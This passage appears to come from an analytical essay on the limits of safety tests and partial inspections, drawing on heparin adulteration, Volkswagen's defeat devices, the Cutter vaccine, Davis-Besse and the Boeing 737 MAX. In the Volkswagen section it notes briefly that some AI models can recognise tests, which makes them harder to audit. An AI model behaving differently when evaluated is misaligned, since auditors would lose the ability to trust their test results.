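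Such tests are much less useful when a supplier is looking for something that will pass. Imagine a dishonest heparin supplier who tries ten cheap fillers. The potency test catches nine of them, so it has a 90 percent chance of detecting one picked at random. The supplier then sells heparin mixed with the tenth, and the test catches none of it. Decades of reliable results with honest suppliers would not have revealed this weakness, because those suppliers had never looked for the tenth filler.

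The supplier in this example doesn't need to understand the test. It can work by trial and error, if buyers reject the mixtures that fail and pay for the one that passes. The Pharmacopeia makes this easier by publishing its methods so that honest firms can follow them. In a similar case in 2008, laboratories estimated the protein in Chinese infant formula from its nitrogen content, and suppliers passed the test by adding melamine, an industrial chemical that is rich in nitrogen and damages the kidneys.

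Volkswagen's diesel cars went further, since they behaved differently when tested. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the car recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, so the deception was clearly intentional, whereas intent in the heparin case is in doubt. The laboratory measurements were correct, but the engine seldom ran that way on the road. Some AI models can also recognise tests, which creates a similar problem for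 their auditors.

### Repeating a test and changing it

After the Cutter accident, the Public Health Service decided not to put much effort into repeating the manufacturers' tests, on the grounds that this "adds little to the safety factor". Repeating the heparin potency test or Volkswagen's laboratory test would have made people more confident without making them better informed. If a mixture has 150 units of activity per milligram, every competent laboratory will find about 150 and pass it. A regulator who drove a Volkswagen through the same laboratory cycle again would have triggered the same software.

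The vaccine is a partial exception. Plotting the early curve again would have been useless, but each new tissue test used fresh vaccine and so had another small chance of finding live virus. If a batch had one live particle per 50 cubic centimetres, a manufacturer testing 2.5 cubic centimetres at a time would have needed about 60 rounds to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The new rules sensibly required testing a much larger volume. Even thorough repetition could leave doubt. Langmuir and colleagues describe a lot of vaccine made by Wyeth, another manufacturer, that several laboratories tested extensively in tissue and in monkeys after a suspicious group of polio cases in Maryland. None of them found any virus, and nobody settled whether the cases were a coincidence.

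A test that works on a different principle can find what repeating the same test misses. Repeated clotting tests could not detect a filler that imitated heparin's effect on blood, but a single run of nuclear magnetic resonance could, because the filler had a different molecular structure. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and measured the exhaust on ordinary roads, where Volkswagen's software had no laboratory test to recognise. When laboratories retested Cutter's vaccine, they also injected it into the spines of monkeys whose resistance they had lowered with cortisone. Two lots that had caused no unusual number of cases tested positive, one in tissue culture and the other in these monkeys.

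A second test can catch what the first missed only if it does not share the weakness that caused the miss. Cutter's original tests of its polio vaccine, in tissue and in monkeys, worked on different principles, but both used small amounts of vaccine and missed the live virus. For both the vaccine and heparin, no test was different enough to reveal the danger before patients received the product.

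The US Pharmacopeia added nuclear magnetic resonance and capillary electrophoresis to its heparin standard in 2008. It publishes those methods too, so a supplier looking for another filler can find out which tests the filler would have to pass.

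## Partial findings treated as permission: Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX

The companies that released Cutter's vaccine and the contaminated heparin did not realise how much their tests could miss, but in 2001 the NRC knew of a gap. It had asked for an inspection of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and when the operator wanted to postpone it, the agency let the plant keep running for about seven more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the water.

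The second case is the Boeing 737 MAX. FAA engineers reviewed an early version of one of its flight-control functions. Boeing then made the function much more powerful, and the FAA approved the airliner.

### How a leaking nozzle corrodes a reactor

The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was a dome of carbon steel more than six inches (about 17 centimetres) thick, lined with stainless steel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contained boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. The acid can corrode carbon steel, but the stainless steel lining resists it.

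The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that can crack under stress in hot water. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do little harm. But some of the acid can stay liquid and become concentrated. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests in which such solutions corroded steel at about four inches a year, and says this could happen with leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure.

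A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water out but seldom breaks the nozzle. The NRC and the industry worried mainly about cracks around the nozzle, which can break it off and let the pressure inside the reactor shoot it out of the head. In 1993 they agreed that lengthwise cracks were not urgent, partly because they expected inspectors to notice a leak well before it seriously damaged the head, which would be possible only if inspectors could see the head.

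### What the inspections could see

Inspectors at Davis-Besse could see only part of the domed reactor vessel head. Insulation sat above the dome, leaving a two-inch gap at the top. Inspectors pushed a camera on a pole through 18 openings around the edge, each five inches by seven, but could not see the very top. Engineers had proposed cutting larger access holes. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the plant's managers cancelled the work in 1992, approved it in 1998 and later put it off until 2004, partly because of the budget. Every other operator of a reactor of this make had cut the larger holes by the time the NRC checked.

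Most of the record of the inspections comes from an appeals court opinion in a criminal case, *United States v. Geisen*, which NRC (2010) attached to a later legal motion. Limits on the workers' radiation dose kept the 1996 inspection to one hour. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer in charge, estimated that it had covered 50 or 60 percent of the head. In 1998 an uneven layer of boric acid, with some large lumps, covered most of the head. In 2000 the deposits kept the camera out of five of the openings. Workers loosened the deposits with hot water and metal bars, but a thick mass remained near the top, in places solid up to the insulation. The engineer responsible for the cleaning had placed a hold on the head that required action before the plant restarted. David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted the hold on the grounds that workers would clean off all the deposits before the restart, but they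 did not.

Each time, staff blamed the deposits on leaking joints above the head. Those joints had a history of leaks, so this was a reasonable explanation for some of the acid. But it left staff with no reason to look for a second source, and the deposits hid the places where a cracked nozzle would have been visible.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes another sign, a rise in unexplained leakage from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the rate fell to between 0.15 and 0.25. That was still at least two and a half times the old level, but the NRC did not pursue it because the legal limit was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the worst nozzle had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The limit served as a proxy for the reactor's soundness, but a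 leak far below it could destroy the reactor head.

Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times. Filters clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about all this but not what it could mean. The NRC gave the plant less attention because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer.

### What FirstEnergy told the regulator

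In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, due to start on 31 March 2002, and based its case on the three past inspections.

FirstEnergy's claims about those inspections kept changing. An early draft of its first letter said staff had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000. After Goyal questioned this, FirstEnergy changed it to a "majority", and then to 90 percent. The letter it sent in September said the two-inch gap did not impede inspection. On a call in October, Geisen told the NRC that inspectors had examined the whole head and that deposits had blocked the view of only five or six nozzles.

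On 17 October the company sent a table showing the condition of each nozzle at each inspection. At Geisen's trial, an expert for the government went through the videos and made a separate count. The last column below gives the nozzles that could be seen well enough for the kind of examination the NRC wanted.

| Inspection | Viewed, according to FirstEnergy | Visible, government's count | Visible well enough |
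|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The appeals court noted that the letter claimed only that inspectors had "viewed" the nozzles, not that they had examined them to the NRC's standard. But the letter's figure for 2000 is nearly twice the number of nozzles that the government counted as visible at all.

FirstEnergy then used the 1996 inspection, which had taken an hour and covered only part of the head, to calculate how long the whole head would be safe. It reasoned that since the nozzles had been free of leaks in 1996, no crack could have started before May of that year. Even in the worst case, it calculated, a crack would take seven and a half years to grow to a dangerous size, so the reactor would be safe until late 2003.

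In November Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the videos. Allen Hiser, who was present, testified that Geisen skipped passages with heavy deposits and did not play the tape of the most recent inspection, in 2000, but told them it was even worse than the one they were watching. Geisen testified that he had shown all of the 1996 video.

In a 2006 settlement, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. A jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted a contractor who had coordinated the letters. Geisen maintained that he had not known the statements were false, and the trial judge called it a close case, but the appeals court upheld his conviction.

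### The shutdown order

NRC staff had doubts from the start. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on licence changes, which lists five safety principles. In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of them, compliance with the inspection rules. GAO reports that they later doubted even that one, although the NRC denies it.

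On 21 November a senior NRC official sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. About a week later the NRC told FirstEnergy that the commissioners had the order, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand, and to shut down by 16 February instead of 31 March. The NRC accepted within days.

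One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing", because running the plant slightly cooler for seven weeks would hardly affect crack growth. Staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but they learned after approving the plan that this person would also have other duties. GAO found no analysis of whether the measures brought the plant into line with the five principles, and no record of the meeting at which the NRC made its decision. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until December 2002, a year after the decision and nine months after workers found the damage.

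Before accepting, NRC managers asked the staff whether they were worried about running until February. Some were, but none said that the cracking was probably bad enough to make a nozzle break off. The managers took this as agreement that the plant was safe. But nobody had seen the nozzles properly, so the staff couldn't have known whether one was about to fail, and their silence on that point was weak evidence of safety.

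The NRC's Inspector General criticised the agency in December 2002 for demanding "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. Proving a leak required an inspection, which in turn required a shutdown, a situation GAO called a Catch-22. The Commission rejected the criticism in a letter of January 2003 (NRC 2003). It explained that it would have needed a confirmed leak to act on a breach of the plant's licence, but that the draft order rested on a lack of reasonable assurance of safety, which did not require proof. If so, the agency had the power to act on the evidence it already had. Whether it should have depends heavily on its estimate of the risk.

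### The risk estimate

NRC staff estimated that a nozzle would crack and break off about once in 50 years of operation. FirstEnergy supplied the other figure, a 1 in 370 chance that such a break would go on to damage the reactor core. Multiplied together, these give about 1 in 18,500 a year. The staff counted seven weeks as a tenth of a year and rounded the result to 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks is closer to 0.13 of a year, which gives about 1 in 140,000.)

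GAO and the NRC later disagreed about which of these numbers to compare with the agency's limits. Under the licensing guidance, staff would generally refuse a change that raised the yearly frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 or more. GAO compared that limit with 1 in 18,500 and concluded that the risk was too high. NRC (2004) replied that 1 in 18,500 was only an intermediate step, since nobody had proposed running the plant for a whole year. It said the increase averaged over the year was within the limit.

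The NRC is right that seven weeks are less dangerous than 52. But its guidance for temporary changes treated an increase of more than 1 in 2 million in the probability of core damage as unacceptable, and the NRC's figure for the seven weeks was ten times that. Officials told GAO that the agency had accepted much higher risks at other plants, which may be true, but they had not written down why this one was acceptable.

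A more serious problem was that the estimate covered only one way the head could fail, cracking around a nozzle, and ignored corrosion. The three nuclear engineers who advised GAO said the NRC should have considered corrosion, since it had been observed at French plants and measured in laboratory tests. They also thought a proper analysis of the uncertainty would have shown that the estimate was of little use.

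The NRC replied that a risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the operator. Its staff believed that workers had removed the boric acid from the head, and leaks at the six sister plants had left dry crystals and no corrosion. This is a fair excuse for some of the staff, given what FirstEnergy had told them, but not a complete one, because Hiser and others had seen some of the deposits on video and FirstEnergy had written in its letters that crystals had hidden some nozzles in 2000.

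The estimate also depended on the old inspections. The NRC wrote in its reasons that it had given credit "only to the [FirstEnergy] inspection performed in 1996", so the staff had been sceptical enough to discount the two later ones. But in 1996, by the government's count, inspectors had a good enough view of only 28 of the 69 nozzles, or 41 percent. Goyal's own estimate of 50 or 60 percent of the head had been in the plant's files for five years.

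It is unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. One official, who had favoured the shutdown order, told GAO that the data were too poor for a good estimate. Another had ignored the estimate and recommended accepting the company's offer. Others said they had relied on the estimate.

### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down in mid-February 2002. By the court's count, inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, four of them at the very top of the head, out of the camera's view. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) counts three that had leaked. In early March, as workers repaired one of these, it tipped sideways. They cleared away the boric acid around it and found a hole about the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which was less than a third of an inch thick, was bulging slightly and had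 begun to crack.

An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. In 2004 the agency estimated that the lining might have lasted another two to 13 months, with large uncertainties. FirstEnergy had originally planned to shut the reactor down on 31 March, six weeks after the actual shutdown and not far short of the lower estimate.

If the lining had burst, the plant would have relied on its emergency cooling. According to the NRC's published Q&A on the incident, that system could cope with a break 20 times as large. But investigators also found design problems in the emergency pumps and a risk that debris would clog the drain that supplies them. The NRC's 2005 analysis estimated the added chance of core damage from all these faults at 6 in 1,000, some 1,200 times the estimate behind the February date. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later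 one covers more faults and a longer period. A preliminary version of the analysis, announced in September 2004, covered the year before the discovery (NRC, 2004).

The plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost to FirstEnergy of about $640 million. An ordinary refuelling shutdown cost about $60 million.

### The regulator's defence

The Commission accepted that the NRC should have recognised the signs of corrosion, but defended the decision to wait until February. It argued that the August request had always allowed operators to justify a later date, that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so, and that none of the expert staff had seen a significant safety concern. It denied the Inspector General's claim that the NRC had waited largely to save FirstEnergy money. GAO found nothing in the records to settle that dispute.

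The Commission also argued that the inspection had proved its staff right, since the cracks were the size and type they had predicted. It called criticism based on the corrosion "Monday-morning quarterbacking", because nobody at the NRC had known about it.

Some of this is persuasive. As the NRC pointed out, a shutdown in December would have revealed the same hole. The problem had been growing for years, so the seven extra weeks added little to it. The agency's larger failure was missing the problem in 1998 or 2000. It is also unfair to judge a decision only by facts that came out later.

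The claim that the cracks confirmed the decision to run the reactor is much weaker, because they confirmed only a forecast about cracks. The NRC had asked for an inspection of the top of the reactor head because nobody had seen it properly, and the damage there was worse than anything in the forecast. GAO said the NRC had kept too few records for outsiders to judge the decision, but did not call it wrong.

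### A function that grew after its review

At Davis-Besse, the regulator gave too much weight to old inspection results. With the 737 MAX, some FAA engineers were working from an outdated description of the aircraft.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 with larger engines, which it mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engine casings produce extra lift, which tends to push the nose even higher. The control column then becomes easier to pull back when the rules require it to become harder. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

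In the first design, MCAS acted only in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Boeing dropped the g-force condition because g-forces are normal in slow flight. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the tail's full travel in that direction, because the tail has less effect at low speed.

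The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. After the change, one faulty sensor could push the nose down in ordinary flight. If the pilot corrected the tail with the switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after the change. The rating allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew for a runaway tail stabiliser. According to a 2019 report by the NTSB, Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without warning. It had not simulated a failed sensor, which also sets off a shaking control column and false warnings about speed and height. The pilots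 in both accidents faced all of these at once.

### What Boeing checked and what the FAA saw

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work. Early in the programme, the FAA had delegated about a third of the plans for showing that the MAX met the rules, and by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself, but delegated that too while MCAS still looked like a minor function for rare manoeuvres.

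The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that FAA test pilots knew Boeing had changed MCAS to work at low speed, but that the FAA engineers certifying the system and the group that sets pilot training requirements did not know. Boeing had not sent them revised safety documents. The Inspector General found that FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail in early 2019, after the first crash.

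The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in its October 2019 report. Boeing had described MCAS piecemeal, in separate documents to separate groups, and nobody at the FAA had assessed it as a whole. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on some Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf.

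The House Transportation Committee's report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this session, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

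Boeing had a financial stake in pilot training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator sessions to fly the MAX. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the change to MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

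### What the certificate was taken to mean

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors was reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

Within ten days Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, without naming MCAS. Boeing began work on new software, and told the public in November that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. The company could cite a valid certificate, but the FAA's specialists had never assessed the version of MCAS that was flying.

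In December 2018, FAA analysts also estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, assuming that pilots who had read the notice would cope. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had cut the power to the tail motor, as the notice instructed, but at that speed they could not turn the tail back by hand.

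China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union the day after that. On 12 March the FAA said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents.

### Review, design and training

Better review might not have prevented the MAX crashes, because the design and the assumptions about pilots were faulty. Boeing's engineers knew how strong MCAS had become and that it used one sensor, and they still rated the hazard no higher than "major". An FAA engineer who accepted the four-second assumption might well have agreed with them. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer.

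That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the record of what the FAA was not told. A reviewer who knew about both the 2.5-degree limit and the ten-second simulator result would have had good reason to reject the rating, and a more severe rating would normally have required a second sensor. The review failures removed the best chance of catching the fault, though they probably did not cause it.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that the company had followed its usual design and certification steps, and that pilots had not always completed the procedures. In October he told Congress that Boeing had made mistakes. The company said in response to the House report that it had learned hard lessons, and that the redesigned aircraft had been through an unusually thorough review. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and can't overpower the pilot.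 Pilots also train for it in a simulator. The FAA promised to improve the flow of information between its offices and give more attention to how pilots behave.

Both had also maintained that the original aircraft complied with the rules. The House committee concluded that the rules themselves were flawed, because two compliant aircraft had crashed in less than five months.

### Delegation in 2026

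The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more say over which company employees may act on its behalf, and makes it an offence for managers to interfere with them. The FAA must also review assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features.

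In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the issuing of the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates cover how well each aircraft was built, not whether its design is sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The FAA's final check had not caught that fault either. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's authority to do delegated work for three years from June 2025, so in 2026 Boeing employees still check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, under closer supervision than in 2016.

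### Who had to prove what

The NRC's request of August 2001 put the burden of proof on the operators, who had to inspect or justify waiting. By November the burden had shifted to NRC staff, who, according to the Inspector General, had to explain why 31 December mattered more for safety than 1 January. No one could, because any deadline is partly arbitrary, and the staff had chosen this one to give plants five months to prepare. FirstEnergy could have faced an equally awkward question about how it knew what was under the deposits.

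After the Lion Air crash, the FAA presumed that the MAX's certification was sound and looked for evidence strong enough to overturn it. China and the European Union grounded the MAX with less information than the FAA had, because they asked whether they could still be confident in the aircraft. The FAA's approach has an advantage, because a regulator that grounds aircraft or closes reactors on every suspicion will usually do so needlessly and harm the people who depend on them. But the approach makes sense only when the original approval covered the thing now in doubt, and the MAX's approval did not cover MCAS.

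In both cases, the people closest to the evidence knew its limits, but most of the people who made the decision did not. Goyal wrote in 1996 that the inspection had reached 50 or 60 percent of the head. FirstEnergy wrote in its October 2001 letter that it had covered the "entire" head, and the NRC counted it simply as an inspection in its risk estimate. Boeing's engineers knew that the early assessment of MCAS described a 0.6-degree system, but the FAA's training specialists kept relying on that description after it was no longer true. Both agencies could have found this out without a better instrument. An NRC reviewer could have asked for the 1996 report, and an FAA engineer could have asked what had changed since the last safety assessment.

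## When a partial inspection is worse than none

If nobody had inspected the reactor head at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy would have had much less to show the NRC, and the plant might have shut down in December 2001. This suggests that a partial inspection can leave people less safe than no inspection, but there is a well-known argument in decision theory that it shouldn't.

### Why free information should not hurt

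In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can expect to do at least as well by using free evidence as by ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931.

The proof is short. Suppose someone must choose between several actions and can first see the result of a free test. Whatever the result, they can still do what they would have done without it. If the result makes another action look better, they can switch and expect to gain. Write P(e) for the chance of result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected value of action a once that result is known. Then

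Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the expected value of picking the best action after each result, and the right side is the expected value of picking one action in advance.

Good assumed that the person updates their beliefs correctly, that the test is free, and that running it does not affect how well any action turns out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the error in assumptions like these.

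Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, an inspection can lead to more accidents. Suppose the inspection from the earlier arithmetic, which finds 24 percent of faults, is used on a product with a 10 percent chance of a fault. A fault that reaches customers costs the manufacturer $1 million, and a separate $45,000 safeguard would stop half of the faults that reach it. Without an inspection, the safeguard saves an expected $50,000, so a rational manufacturer buys it. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is 7.8 percent and the safeguard saves only $39,000, so the manufacturer drops it. If inspection and repairs are free, the manufacturer's expected cost falls from $95,000 to $76,000, as Good's theorem predicts. But the share of products that reach customers with a fault rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent, which may leave customers worse off if the $1 million does not cover all the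 harm they suffer.

A clean result can also do harm in ways that break Good's assumptions:

- **People overread it.** Suppose the safeguard costs only $10,000. It is still worth keeping after a clean result, and the expected cost with both protections is $48,000. A manufacturer who takes "no fault found" to mean "no fault" will drop it and face an expected cost of $76,000, compared with $60,000 if nobody had inspected.
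- **Other people drop their safeguards.** Good's proof concerns one person who sees the evidence and makes the decision. In a factory or power station, several people may each relax a little after the same report, without knowing that the others are doing so too.
- **Somebody uses it to persuade others.** The person presenting the result may want a particular decision and leave out the limits of the inspection, as FirstEnergy did. A listener who suspects this can discount the result, but has to guess by how much.

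### How much slackening cancels the benefit

If the manufacturer fixes every fault that the inspection finds, the same figures show how much relaxation would make the inspection harmful.

| Protection | Faults that get through, per 1,000 products |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Inspection only | 76 |
| Safeguard only | 50 |
| Both | 38 |

Adding the inspection to the safeguard is an improvement, from 50 to 38. Replacing the safeguard with the inspection makes things worse, from 50 to 76. Somewhere in between, the two effects cancel. If the safeguard loses a share x of its effect, it stops 0.5(1 − x) of the remaining faults, and the break-even point is where

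76 × [1 − 0.5(1 − x)] = 50

This gives x = 0.316. If the clean result reduces the safeguard's effect by more than about 32 percent, everyone would have been safer without the inspection.

In general, if the inspection finds a share q of the faults and the safeguard stops a share s, the break-even loss is

x = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

A weak inspection is most dangerous when added to a system that already works well, because a strong safeguard has to weaken only slightly before the inspection does more harm than good. With the same inspection, which finds 24 percent of faults, a safeguard that stops 80 percent of faults can lose only 8 percent of its effect before more faults get through than before, and one that stops 90 percent can lose only 3.5 percent. If the inspection finds more faults than the safeguard stops, replacing the safeguard entirely with the inspection does no harm.

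In this model, the two protections are independent, so the safeguard stops half of the faults the inspection missed, just as it would stop half of all faults. In practice, both may catch the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. In the extreme case, the safeguard would have stopped all 24 of the faults that the inspection finds. Then 50 faults get through with or without the inspection, and any slackening of the safeguard does net harm. At the opposite extreme, the inspection finds only faults that the safeguard would have missed. Then only 26 get through, and the safeguard can lose 48 percent of its effect before the inspection's benefit is gone.

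### Cars, helmets and masks

The best-known claim that people cancel out the benefit of a safety measure comes from economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the car safety rules the United States introduced in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices. In 1975 Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset nearly all of this benefit by driving less carefully. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars but to have led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

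Others soon got different results. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but far too little to cancel the effect of the devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws between 1983 and 1997. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5.9 percent fall in the death rate among people in cars, with little sign of riskier driving. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stood by the theory and said the remaining debate was about the size of the effect.

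Research on bicycle helmets has followed a similar pattern. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that they were testing an eye tracker and mounted it on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, even though a helmet could not protect them from anything in the experiment. This doesn't show that helmets make cyclists ride more dangerously. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, describes an analysis in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

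The Covid-19 pandemic produced better experiments. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports field and laboratory studies in which people stood closer to someone in a mask, and the more they believed in the mask's protection, the closer they stood. The shorter distance did not cancel the mask's benefit, even in an extreme case the researchers calculated, in which people stood unusually close and the mask filtered out only half of what passed through it. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used mobile location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more often. They could not tell whether infections rose or fell overall. A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found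 no risk compensation and described the evidence for the hypothesis as "controversial, fragile".

On this evidence, people sometimes relax, but seldom enough to cancel the benefit of a measure that works. This is less reassuring for partial inspections than for seat belts. A seat belt gives so much protection that a driver would have to become much more reckless to cancel that benefit. Because an inspection that finds a quarter of the faults gives little protection, a smaller loss of care could cancel its benefit.

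### Double checking

Second checks are closer to the case where an inspection has come back clean, because the second person often knows what the first one found. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

In an experiment reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly checked and marked, and the robot was right every time until the last quarter of the experiment, when it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and both thought they had done well. The students with the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking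 at.

That is a loss of about 22 percent of the second check's effect. It did no overall harm, because the robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects. Provided they left its correct marks in place, students with the robot would have let only about two defects through, while students alone missed about a fifth of them. If the robot had found only 24 percent of the defects and the students had slackened just as much, about 29 percent would have got through, more than students missed alone. People might well trust such a poor robot less, but the experiment did not test that.

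In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), volunteers who shared the job of monitoring an automatic system each found 25 percent fewer of its failures than volunteers working alone, so a pair did no better than one person. When volunteers expected feedback on their own performance, sharing the job no longer made them miss more failures, and pairs did better than individuals.

Loafing does not always happen. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), the study closest to crack inspection, tested for it in the evaluation of inspection data. People who believed that a colleague would repeat their work tried as hard as those working alone. Those told that a more experienced inspector had gone first did better than expected. Bertović attributes this partly to limitations of the experiments and partly to people compensating for a partner's possible mistakes.

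### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 of them, or 1 percent, were checked independently, with neither nurse influencing the other. In 92.5 percent of cases, one nurse told the other something that could sway the check.

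These double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. Where double checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it, or perhaps more careful nurses choose to double-check more often.

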